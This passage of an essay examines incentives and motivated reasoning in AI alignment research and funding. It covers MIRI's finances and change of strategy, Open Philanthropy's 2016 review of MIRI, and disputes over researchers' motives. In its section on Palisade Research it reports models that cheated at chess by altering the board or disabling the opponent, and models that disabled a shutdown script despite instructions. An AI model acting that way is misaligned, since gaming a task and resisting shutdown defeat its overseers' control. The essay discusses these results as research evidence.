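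The article also quotes a group of researchers who see a risk of "groupthink" in studies of AI systems that scheme against their developers. A small, tight-knit set of authors wrote most of these studies, and many of them already expected very powerful AI soon. The critics compare the studies to research on language in apes fifty years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. This is a reason to check the studies carefully, though nobody can tell from the authors' friendships whether a particular model schemed. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports many safety organisations.

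### Judging research without outcome trials

Some alignment research resembles a psychotherapy trial. A team testing its new way to catch an AI misbehaving against an older method may spend weeks adjusting its own method and an afternoon on the competitor, much as a therapist might train one group of colleagues better than another. This probably happens in some alignment experiments. Psychotherapists have found a partial remedy. Maddox and Berle recommend a 2018 trial in which established experts in each of two treatments supervised the therapists delivering it, so both treatments had a committed supporter.

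Unlike the psychotherapy findings, claims that a rival alignment agenda is worthless don't come from trials. Two schools of therapy can disagree about why patients recover, but they can usually agree on a questionnaire that measures whether patients have recovered. Alignment researchers have no such measure for the hard problem, which many of them expect to appear only in systems that nobody has built yet. The psychotherapy evidence suggests that allegiance distorts results more when methods are weak, so it is reasonable to guess that it distorts judgements of alignment research a lot. But a donor can't use the correlation of 0.262 to work out how far to discount a theorist's opinion of an experiment.

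The effects that Li and Boudreau's group found, like the political bias in Thaler's experiment, are too small on their own to make someone call an equally good rival agenda worthless. Feuding camps may well be more biased than medical researchers, but a donor can't discount a sweeping dismissal just because people favour their own side.

A small bias could still matter a lot if the rival work is only slightly useful. A camp that gives such work a quality weight of 0 instead of 0.1 is wrong by a tenth of the scale, about as much as the gap between Boudreau's reviewers. In the earlier example of a camp of 20, that error makes a new member look about six times too valuable. The donor also can't correct the error by scaling up the camp's estimate, because any multiple of 0 is still 0.

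## What researchers and their organisations gain

Even a researcher with no loyalty to any camp has a salary, a reputation and skills that took years to learn. The value of all of these may depend on which verdict on alignment research people accept. Some of these interests give a researcher a motive to accept the dismissal claim and others a motive to reject it, and one person can have both kinds.

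### Which verdict each interest favours

Donations matter most to small institutes. In the earlier example, a camp of 20 looked up to 50 times as valuable once a donor judged the rest of the field worthless, while a camp of 400 looked only 2.5 times as valuable. The large camp does better if donors think most existing work is useful but unfinished. Neither camp gains if donors believe the problem is nearly solved or that nobody can solve it.

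Salaries and company shares give researchers at AI companies a reason to judge mainstream methods more kindly. A researcher who improves training on human feedback keeps her job only while the company thinks the method helps. If she also owns shares, she gains when the company can keep building more capable models, so she has a reason to like any theory of safety that permits this, even one that makes her own team look unnecessary.

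Safety nonprofits can have a weaker version of the same interest. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. The next wave of such funding, which Stan estimates at $40 billion a year, depends on two stock-market listings. A group that investigates AI companies may therefore need those companies to prosper. This gives it a reason to hope that development needn't stop, though no reason to prefer one alignment agenda to another.

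Researchers can gain status from either verdict. A theorist who convinces people that only a handful of researchers see the real problem becomes one of the handful, while an experimenter's publications bring more respect if the experiments matter. Harsh verdicts also strain working relationships, since people rarely enjoy working with someone who has called their research worthless.

The camps tend to have different skills, and researchers would like alignment to need the skills they have, whether they are mathematicians or machine-learning engineers who run experiments. Some people in the safety community suspect their colleagues of believing in machine-learning research because they enjoy doing it. The usual reply is that anyone who just wants to do enjoyable machine-learning work can find it elsewhere, often for more money. A theorist who has spent ten years on idealised agents has fewer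 alternatives, and so probably has more to lose if the experimenters are right.

Researchers all favour their own agenda, at least while they still believe in it, because they want their past work to have been worthwhile. Once they conclude that their agenda has failed, they can take comfort in believing that nobody else could have succeeded either.

### How easy problems hold on to people

A field can fill up with easy work even if nobody has any of these interests. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, which accuses most of the field of streetlighting, Wentworth imagines two new computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who enter alignment through the same sort of training programme or small grant. Alice spends a few months on ELK, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. She learns why it is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends his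 months on debate between AIs. He gets small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing for humanity's survival, but funders can see Bob's results much more easily than they can measure what the results are worth.

An invented example shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between a hard problem and an easy one, and each year 60% of those on the hard problem leave, compared with 20% of those on the easy one. After three years, about 3 people are still working on the hard problem and 26 on the easy one, which is nearly nine in ten of those left. Nobody has to lie or reason badly for this to happen, since Alice and the funders are right that she has made no progress, and Bob is right that he has results.

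Selection also distorts the headcount that donors use to measure neglectedness, because it leaves out people who tried a problem and left. If 50 people have tried the hard problem and only three remain, the field looks neglected, but the other 47 people's failures lower the value of sending another person.

He applies the same idea to AI companies, using the example of a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to build human-level AI. Sam also needs a safety strategy, either as political cover or because he is sincerely worried but prone to rationalising. He consults two thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer believes alignment is very difficult and impossible to achieve while racing. A motivated reader could take Paul's view to allow racing in some circumstances. Sam adopts Paul's view, and the version that spreads through his company is more favourable to racing than anything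 Paul believes. The names obviously allude to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano.

In Wentworth's story, Paul doesn't have to change his views to please anyone. A company that can choose among several honest thinkers can pick the one whose conclusions let it continue. Donors therefore can't learn much from a company's endorsement about whether a safety theory is right, but the endorsement isn't evidence that the theory is wrong. Wentworth offers the story as a model and doesn't document how any real company made its choice. Even so, a reviewer who rated his post as harmful overall agreed that companies have a real incentive to think alignment is easy.

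### Flinching

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because he sees newcomers drift towards easy problems before anyone has had time to reward them. His third invented researcher, Carol, starts on ELK and notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors at all, but within seconds she finds she has no idea where to begin and goes back to something easier.

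Carol finds a justification only afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and say that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that the easier version will still bring some useful progress, or that it will help align near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problem. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

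This is much closer to motivated reasoning than selection is, though Carol wants relief from being stuck, not money. Wentworth's one piece of evidence from outside alignment is a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* at the first attempt. He says they very reliably added a false assumption and declared the level impossible without it. The comparison is suggestive, but the game's designer made sure that every level had a solution. Nobody has shown that the hard problem has one, so a researcher who calls part of it impossible might be correct.

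The flinching model is also very hard to test by argument, because Wentworth expects anyone who loses one rationalisation to promptly find another. He therefore doesn't think the details of each one matter. But honest researchers give the same reasons as Carol. Scientists routinely solve a simplified problem first, and some simplifications turn out to keep most of what matters. Wentworth admits that he is speculating about what other people are thinking and apologises for being unfair to them. The reviewer who rated the post as harmful called this speculation armchair psychology about the defects of people who disagree with Wentworth.

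### Theorists can be Bob or Carol too

Wentworth thinks the people he met at ILIAD largely escape both mechanisms, because they were making progress. But Bob also thinks he is making progress, and he has results to show for it. Wentworth distinguishes the two cases by his own judgement that Bob's problem isn't a likely bottleneck, and Bob would dispute that judgement.

A theorem is a tangible result, and other mathematicians can often check it more easily than they could repeat a large experiment. Selection could therefore fill a theoretical agenda with people who prove elegant things about agents unlike any real AI. Theorists can also flinch. Suppose a theorist called Dana starts to wonder whether her assumptions hold for any neural network. She can't see how to find out, so she goes back to proving theorems and later explains that somebody has to understand the ideal case first. Her explanation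 may be sound or an excuse, and it is as hard for an outsider to tell which as it is with Carol's.

In Wentworth's model, researchers on an agenda that produced neither theorems nor experiments would give up like Alice or lose their grants. The agenda could survive if its donors judged it by something other than results, such as how much they agreed with its founders about the danger. Selection would then happen among donors instead of researchers, as those who wanted results left and those who shared the founders' outlook stayed.

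In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a donor wanted concrete outputs to judge MIRI by. A staff member answered that MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had done before, so outsiders could learn little about future projects from its past, except that a recent book showed it could change direction and succeed. The exchange concerned MIRI's public campaign, not its mathematics. But the same answer would protect any agenda whose results are hard to check, and a donor who accepts it is relying on trust in the staff.

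Large gifts can protect an agenda too. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced a gift from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, which MIRI sold for about $15.6 million. MIRI could spend up to $2.5 million of it in each of the next four years and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. Money on such terms keeps an institute open through several years of poor research results. The gift arrived five months after Soares wrote that MIRI's main research push had largely failed, so a lack of results hadn't driven every donor away.

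### MIRI abandons its own programme

MIRI is the hardest case for anyone who thinks claims that rival research is worthless are just fundraising. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It turned to alignment around 2003, made agent foundations its focus in 2013, and moved to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. For years it raised money for this research, including most of the $14.7 million that Open Philanthropy had given it by July 2022, a total reported in the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

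Soares announced in December 2020 that the 2017 push had failed, and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 it put policy and communications ahead of research. It now thought it "very unlikely" that the alignment field would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it wanted governments to agree to halt work on smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), its filing for 2024, describes its main programmes as research that supports AI governance and outreach to policymakers and the public.

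MIRI stopped thinking highly of its own research but kept its low opinion of other people's. An institute that cared only about grants for its own research would have kept calling it promising. In the terms of the first section, MIRI now gives low weight to its own camp's work as well as its rivals', so it can no longer argue that its research is neglected.

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects MIRI's tax filings, which show what the organisation was risking and how much its two best-known figures were paid.

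| Year | Contributions | Net assets at end of year | Yudkowsky's pay | Soares's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.5 million | $8.6 million | $148,000 | $128,000 |
| 2020 | $7.6 million | $9.6 million | $150,000 | $130,000 |
| 2021 | $25.8 million | $29.6 million | $166,000 | $130,000 |
| 2022 | $1.6 million | $23.8 million | $188,000 | $167,000 |
| 2023 | $1.2 million | $19.7 million | $573,000 | $207,000 |
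| 2024 | $0.6 million | $15.2 million | $600,000 | $237,000 |

*Pay excludes other compensation, such as benefits.*

When Soares declared the research a failure, donors had just given MIRI more than in any of the previous ten years, which suggests that income was not his main concern. The later fall in contributions is weaker evidence of this, because it began before the change of strategy, MIRI ran no fundraisers between 2019 and 2025, and the 2021 total includes the cryptocurrency gifts. MIRI also had more than three years' spending in reserve by the end of 2022, so it could afford to act on its beliefs. The same decision would have been stronger evidence of sincerity if MIRI had had only three months' money.

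By late 2025 MIRI needed donors again. It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve, $6 million short of the two years' spending it likes to hold, and didn't know how many past funders would support its new work (MIRI, 2025). The appeal raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target, about as much as donors had given from 2022 to 2024 combined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, provided $1.6 million of that in matching money. About 155 returning donors gave 62% of the rest, and 195 new donors gave 38%.

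Two large gifts followed, from Dustin Moskovitz and an anonymous donor, bringing the total to about $16.3 million, or two years of MIRI's projected budget. MIRI announced in 2026 that its reserves had roughly tripled. Its new message has therefore turned out to be lucrative. But MIRI could hardly have counted on this in 2023, and its income has often depended on cryptocurrency prices, which are unrelated to its opinions. In the same announcement, it noted that donors with cryptocurrency had historically given more in boom years.

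### The interests MIRI still has

The change of strategy removed MIRI's main financial reason to call its own research neglected, but its public campaign still depends on alignment research in general going badly. In the comments on the strategy update, one defender of MIRI's approach said they would be much less keen on government intervention if they expected researchers to solve alignment in time. Another commenter worried that after a few years of apparent progress, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Anyone who stands to lose credibility in this way has a reason to doubt that the progress is real.

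Researchers also have a stake in how their past work is judged. If another camp's methods succeed, MIRI's leaders spent two decades on the wrong ones, but if alignment was too hard for everyone, they failed at something nobody could have done. They may well be right that it was too hard, but their own failure is limited evidence of that. One commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar basic assumptions. On this view, MIRI had mostly learned that one way of thinking didn't work. MIRI's announcement included a dissent from Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, who thought that research was what MIRI did best in the longer run and that it should do more experiments.

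Soares seems to believe what he says. He told an interviewer he had stopped saving for retirement because he thinks AI could cause human extinction within a decade, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026). That makes deliberate exaggeration unlikely, since he will be poorer in old age if he is wrong. But people can reason their way into beliefs that require sacrifices, and once they have made those sacrifices they have one more reason to keep believing.

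### MIRI and Mechanize accuse each other's side

In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which attacks the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI would cause human extinction. The three run Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy. They say the book contains little of the evidence its title would lead readers to expect.

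The argument about motives began in January 2026, in the EA Forum comments on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Nick Laing found the arguments reasonable but struggled to read them in good faith, because the company behind them was in the business of speeding up AI. Yarrow Bouchard replied that the same logic applied to MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky $600,000 and Soares $235,000 a year. Bouchard thought they would lose their jobs if they announced that the risk was low, and that their experience wouldn't transfer to other work.

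The 2024 filing supports both figures, but the strength of a financial motive depends on how much more people earn by keeping their opinion than by changing it. Bouchard assumed that Yudkowsky and Soares would earn very little if they changed their minds. Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, thought the pay was ordinary for the AI industry and that a more optimistic MIRI might even attract more donations, because it would be closer to mainstream opinion. Another commenter pointed out that Soares had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could easily go back to industry. If Kwa and the other commenter are right, Yudkowsky and Soares have little financial motive to keep their opinion, or even have one to change it.

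Yudkowsky's pay tripled in 2023, the year MIRI turned to warning the public, and a critic could argue that the two are linked. But MIRI could already pay such sums before it changed strategy. It paid one employee between $400,000 and $600,000 in each year from 2019 to 2021.

Barnett rejected the charge that money influenced Yudkowsky's views, though he had the most to gain from letting it stand. He guessed that Yudkowsky could easily find work unrelated to AI risk that paid $600,000 a year. He accepted that the charge was more plausible against himself, since he could make far more from his views than Yudkowsky could. In his defence, he said he had been publicly sceptical about AI risk since at least 2023, well before he planned a company, and that he could have kept quiet or started a company that called itself safe. He also thought that friends and colleagues influence people's opinions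 much more than money does.

One reader replied that this shows only that Barnett isn't lying, since people who deceive themselves will often give up a lot to keep their story about themselves consistent. That is fair, but the objection applies equally to Soares's retirement savings, and no sacrifice by either man could refute it.

Yudkowsky gave a different defence, saying he had received a one-off gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his salary, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He had also changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told its main financial supporter, who had been paying for fast progress in AI, that alignment might be a problem, and in the early 2020s he declared that technical alignment work wouldn't finish in time. Telling the supporter took some courage. But both times he moved towards thinking AI more dangerous, and Bouchard had asked what would happen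 if he decided it was safe.

A commenter called David T thought both sides were missing the larger incentive. MIRI's salaries may be modest for Silicon Valley, but they are very high for charitable research. People who hold strong views about AI, hopeful or fearful, can earn far more than people with equally strong views about malaria or factory farming. By this argument, MIRI and Mechanize both benefit if people believe AI is enormously important, so a donor can't correct for this shared bias by listening to both.

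Bouchard later denied believing that money had shaped either side's views and said the aim had been to show how easily anyone can make the accusation. By then the thread contained dozens of remarks about pay and motives but, by Bouchard's count, only one about the essay's substance.

### Is Palisade's research "motivated"?

Palisade Research is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and briefs politicians on the results. In one of its best-known experiments, OpenAI's o1 model tried to beat a strong chess program by altering the board or disabling its opponent. In another, some models disabled a script meant to shut them down, even when the experimenters had told them not to. Palisade reported in its appeal for 2026, *Help keep AI under human control*, that it had enough money for about seven months and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund was matching donations up to $1.1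 million. Alarming results help it raise money, and they also suggest that current training methods leave models hard to control.

One critic argued online that anyone who knew Palisade's opinions could roughly guess its findings, and wondered whether this made the work advocacy, or "motivated research". A Palisade researcher replied that people could also have predicted the results of scientists who suspected that cigarettes cause cancer and wanted to show it, but that good scientists would still have reported negative findings and avoided overstatement. The researcher added that Palisade hadn't been able to predict which models would cheat, that it publishes its transcripts and code, and that it doesn't consider current models dangerous in the way it most fears.

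The reply is right that predictable results don't prove bias, since people who understand a subject well should often guess correctly. Palisade also gives up the claim that would probably raise the most money by saying that current models aren't dangerous. Other people can check its transcripts to see whether a model disabled a script, but they can't tell from them whether Palisade looked for situations in which models were likely to misbehave, which is how a motive would most easily affect this kind of work.

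Looking for situations in which models resist shutdown is legitimate if the aim is to show that this can happen. Palisade calls most current research on model behaviour "existence proofs" and says they reveal less than it would like about when and why models misbehave. Anyone who wants to know how often models resist shutdown would also need to know how many set-ups Palisade tried and what happened in the ones it did not report.

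## How funders judge agendas

The people best able to advise a funder on an alignment agenda usually work on it or on a rival. Experts from outside the field have no stake in either camp, but they may not see why the results matter. Wentworth has argued online that funders who can't judge research themselves defer to whoever passes for an expert, so the average researcher sets the standard. If most alignment research is poor, the people doing it will still tell such a funder that it is good. He thought private AI safety funders did better than a government would, because they understood the problem well enough to care about it. Another researcher disagreed, saying that grantmakers mostly rely on superficial signs and seldom look closely at technical details.

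Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, closely examined MIRI's agent foundations research in 2016 and published its conclusions. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

### The 2016 review of MIRI

MIRI was then spending about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy's staff had talked with MIRI for years and still found the research hard to assess, so they asked MIRI for five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check, such as whether a very late digit of pi is a 5. The fifth dealt with how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

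Open Philanthropy limited MIRI's choice by asking it to favour newer staff, partly to see what an extra researcher might contribute and partly to avoid work that MIRI had done with Paul Christiano, one of the judges.

Four technical advisors, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed the four results that MIRI had written up, with two advisors on each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student from outside the organisation reviewed the same work. The fifth result, logical induction, existed only as a presentation, which Christiano assessed with Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make AI safer. The advisors then met for a day with Dewey, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation.

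The funders concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research they might fund. They called the second conclusion particularly tentative. Reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the paper on self-reference, which its outside reviewer admired. The advisors compared the total output, four papers written by seven people, to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and thought that a supervised student would do substantially better.

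The advisors also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning (training large neural networks) led to transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It thought it could have justified any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year and chose the figure that would best signal its attitude. Its reasons were that its assessment might be wrong, that MIRI brought new people and unusual ideas into the field, and that newer research at MIRI might turn out better. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on alignment, which went back to 2001, and the time its senior staff had given to the review. Most of these reasons would have applied even if all five results had been worthless, so the grant is weak evidence of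 the quality weight Open Philanthropy would have given to agent foundations.

### Judges with an approach of their own

Of the four advisors, Olah was at Google Brain, Amodei at OpenAI, Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and Steinhardt at Stanford (MIRI, 2016). All four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on safety problems in modern machine learning. Open Philanthropy's staff also preferred safety research closely tied to leading machine-learning research because they thought it was likely to work best, and they counted MIRI's lack of experience in that field against it.

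Christiano was the most optimistic of the four advisors about MIRI's work, even though he had an agenda of his own, which involved training AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of. This is evidence against the idea that the advisors were simply defending their own agendas. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem better because he had thought about it the longest. But he had also collaborated with MIRI, so friendship could have biased him in its favor. His case is ambiguous in the same way as that of the medical reviewers who knew an applicant's work, whose closeness to it brought both knowledge and bias.

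In 2017, Dewey estimated that a mature version of MIRI's research would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they had little other alignment research to use, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for the alternatives. The main alternative was training AI to reason from human examples and feedback, and he said his view of it drew heavily on Christiano's writing. Christiano's research therefore lowered Dewey's estimate for MIRI's, even though Christiano thought better of MIRI's research than the other advisors did.

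One commenter objected that Christiano's approach might look more promising only because far fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano expected critics to find more problems, but said that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise usefully and that MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems. Any funder comparing an old agenda with a new one may struggle to tell whether the new one has drawn fewer objections because it is better or just because fewer people have read it.

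A figure like Dewey's 10% can support very different grants depending on what it means. In the earlier example of a camp of 20 in a field of 1,000, if the camp's work has a weight of 0.1 and everyone else's has a weight of 1, one more member of the camp is worth about a tenth as much as one more ordinary researcher. But if there is a 10% chance that only the camp's work counts, and otherwise it counts for nothing, the new member is worth five times the headcount figure. Dewey's view was closer to the first case, because he expected other research to make up for most of what theory failed to provide. He still thought it would be wrong to give MIRI's researchers only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than he was. He was ambivalent about funding MIRI's growth, but wanted enough of this work to continue for the field to find out if it was more important than it seemed.

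### What an unfavourable review is worth

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict the results so that Open Philanthropy could decide in advance how to interpret them. Soares published his predictions in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). For each paper, he estimated the chance that reviewers would rate it "good" rather than "meh" or "bad".

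| Paper | Chance of "good" from outside reviewers | Chance of "good" from advisors, for progress by MIRI's standards | Chance of "good" from advisors, for reducing AI risk | How it went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 45% | 20% | Outside reviewers unimpressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 8% | Slightly under 45% | About 20% | Outside reviewers unimpressed; one found gaps in a proof |
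| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | About 45% | About 20% | Very mixed reviews |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 50% | 15% | Outside reviewer impressed |

Soares's predictions were broadly right, but one was too pessimistic and another too optimistic. He gave the paper on self-reference, the last in the table, only a 10% chance of a good outside review, but it got one. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. One outside reviewer then wrote that the main proof of *Asymptotic Convergence* didn't establish its result, though the reviewer suspected that it could be made to with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was a bit lax, and a co-author published clarifications.

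According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for a much longer discussion. If that was true, an unfavourable review was very weak evidence. Suppose a donor starts with a 50% chance that *Inductive Coherence* is real progress. Soares believed that it was, so his forecast gives an 80% chance that an outside reviewer will be unimpressed by real progress. Suppose the chance is 95% if the paper achieves nothing. After an unfavourable review, the probability of real progress is

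(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%.

The donor has learned almost nothing. A favourable review would have raised the probability that the paper makes real progress to 80%, because a reviewer is four times as likely to praise such a paper as an empty one.

But MIRI made the 80% forecast itself. An institute that had achieved nothing could make the same forecast and be right, so the forecast's success is not a sign of hidden quality. The forecast is still useful as a record of what MIRI expected, but a donor who accepts it gives up most of the chance of learning from outsiders that a camp is failing.

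Soares expected more from the advisors, giving them a 45% chance of seeing good progress in *Inductive Coherence* by MIRI's standards. By the same calculation, an unfavourable verdict from one of them should lower the donor's 50% to about 37%. Even this was open to dispute, because members of MIRI's staff later said they had expected the advisors to need technical discussions with them to see why the papers mattered. Open Philanthropy had understood the warning to apply only to the outside reviewers, and each organisation was surprised that the other was surprised.

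The choice of papers also made a poor outcome more likely. Soares had counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as a single result. Open Philanthropy left out a paper that Soares had ranked in his top five and given at least a 40% chance of impressing outside reviewers.

*Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), compiled by Open Philanthropy, includes reviewers' comments as well as their ratings. One professor thought the authors were clever but had no real feel for computer science, though the professor warned that this opinion came from a quick look at a few papers. Another reviewer wanted natural examples in which MIRI's method gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods didn't. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness. He also agreed that neither of the two papers on logical uncertainty was particularly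 compelling alone, but said their value lay in how they fitted together, since combining them had led to logical induction. Others could check that claim once MIRI published the logical induction result.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half its budget. Open Philanthropy attributed the increase in its support largely to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who had an outstanding reputation and cared about AI safety. It had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had by then made more grants in the field. On balance, it was still sceptical of the research because of its advisors' opinions.

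By the reasoning above, one favourable review can outweigh several unfavourable ones, so this wasn't an absurd basis for a grant. But one favourable review is weaker evidence if the funder asked many people. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of praising real progress and a 5% chance of praising an empty paper. At least one of twelve independent reviewers will then praise real progress 93% of the time and an empty paper 46% of the time. If the donor knew only that at least one of the twelve was enthusiastic, their probability that the progress was real would rise from 50% to 67%, compared with 80% if a single reviewer chosen in advance was enthusiastic. Open Philanthropy's announcement doesn't give the number of people it asked about logical induction.

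In February 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a further grant to MIRI of about $2.65 million over two years, a total that includes money it added that November. It saw the arguments for and against much as before, and set the amount by pooling the judgements of a committee. In 2020 it gave another $7.7 million, fifteen times the 2016 grant. The growth in these grants is weak evidence that agent foundations research was improving, because up to 2019 the only new evidence about the research in Open Philanthropy's published reasons was the review of logical induction. MIRI later gave up hope that alignment research would succeed in time.

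### The 20-year condition after ten years

Half of the 20 years have passed, and the most capable AI systems all use deep learning. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that people who expected very powerful AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He now sees continued fast progress as the default. The future in which the advisors expected MIRI's work to be least useful has therefore become much more likely. Dewey's 10% should presumably fall too, since much of his confidence that this research would ever apply came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't resemble the systems of 2017.

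The speed of progress shows that the case the advisors described is probably the relevant one, but it doesn't show that they were right about MIRI's work. Soares had agreed in 2016 that people were unlikely, by default, to have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. He thought he differed from the advisors on two other points. He considered it much harder than they did to align such systems without that understanding, and he thought basic research could more easily change which kind of AI came first.

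Soares's second point has not held up, since no theory from MIRI or anyone else has diverted the industry from deep learning. His first point is still disputed. If it is correct, the success of deep learning has made the world more dangerous without making MIRI's theory more useful, which would count against both the mainstream work and his own.

### What funders have to lose

Funders have their own reasons to reject the claim that almost no existing work addresses the hard problem. If it is true, Coefficient Giving has spent ten years paying mostly for work that misses that problem. Berger's letter lists the launch of the AI safety field among its biggest successes. One of his examples is MATS, a training programme for new researchers, which had five fellows in its first group and now takes about 100 in each. More than 80% of its alumni reportedly work full time in AI safety and security.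 These are real achievements, but they only show that more people nominally work on AI safety, which doesn't rebut Wentworth's complaint that most newcomers work on the wrong things.

Funders' loyalty to past work can also help smaller camps, as it did in 2016, when MIRI received money partly in recognition of what it had done years earlier.

Funders also like results they can evaluate. Open Philanthropy warned MIRI in 2016 that, after two years, it would probably need to see a stronger and "easier-to-evaluate" case for the research, impressive results from the newer machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit. That was a reasonable request, but experimenters can usually meet it sooner than theorists can. Berger says that in early 2025 more capable AI was making experimental safety research easier, and that money and talent had become the main limits on progress. Coefficient Giving's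 spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Someone who accepts the dismissal claim would say that the extra money went to problems that are easier to study rather than those that matter most. Berger could answer that research which has become more productive deserves more money, and that Coefficient Giving deliberately funds a range of approaches because it has no single theory of how to make AI go well.

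The increase also leaves little time for reviews like the one in 2016. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025. Spending 100 hours on each, as Dewey did on MIRI, would have taken over 20,000 hours, or about eleven people working full-time for a year. Coefficient Giving sped up its approval process instead. Most grants are much less controversial than MIRI's and don't need 100 hours, but a funder working at this pace has to rely more on reputation and on advisors it already trusts.

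Reputation matters to funders too. Open Philanthropy twice treated the size of a grant to MIRI as a public signal as well as a way to pay for research. Berger expects the temptation to be cautious to grow as Coefficient Giving works with more donors, but says he wants to keep making bets that look weird.

### Friends, spouses and shares

Grantmakers often come from the same small community as the people they fund. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that many of its staff had close personal ties to groups that benefited from its grants, and said these ties brought useful information as well as conflicts of interest.

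The best-known case came soon after the MIRI review, in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, 60 times what it had just given MIRI. It disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI while also advising Open Philanthropy. Christiano had also joined OpenAI, so two of the four people who had judged MIRI now worked for the new grantee. A critic pointed out that Open Philanthropy didn't seem to have asked any comparably sceptical advisors, such as agent foundations researchers, to examine the OpenAI grant. One defender still thought the grant was a good idea, but agreed that the published explanation didn't reflect well on the funder. MIRI faced a much more demanding public examination than an organisation closer to the funder's leaders and advisors, although this doesn't show that friendship decided either grant.

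That August, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such relationships and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. The organization may still publish a relationship when this would help others learn from its work. Coefficient Giving now requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might affect their work, and to update it at least once a year. The list includes relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and professional mentors.

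Colleagues can use these lists to discount an investigator's opinion, but outside donors usually can't see them. Berger volunteered in his letter that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager. The rules also barely cover intellectual loyalty. An investigator could have believed in one agenda for ten years and regard its rivals as a waste of money, yet have no relationship to declare. Requiring such people to withdraw would remove much of the available expertise, so it might be better to publish which agenda each advisor favours. Readers of the 2016 review could work this out for themselves.

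Some ties involve ownership. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who fund most of Coefficient Giving's grants, invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson said the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). This removes the simplest conflict of interest, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

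### A field with one dominant funder

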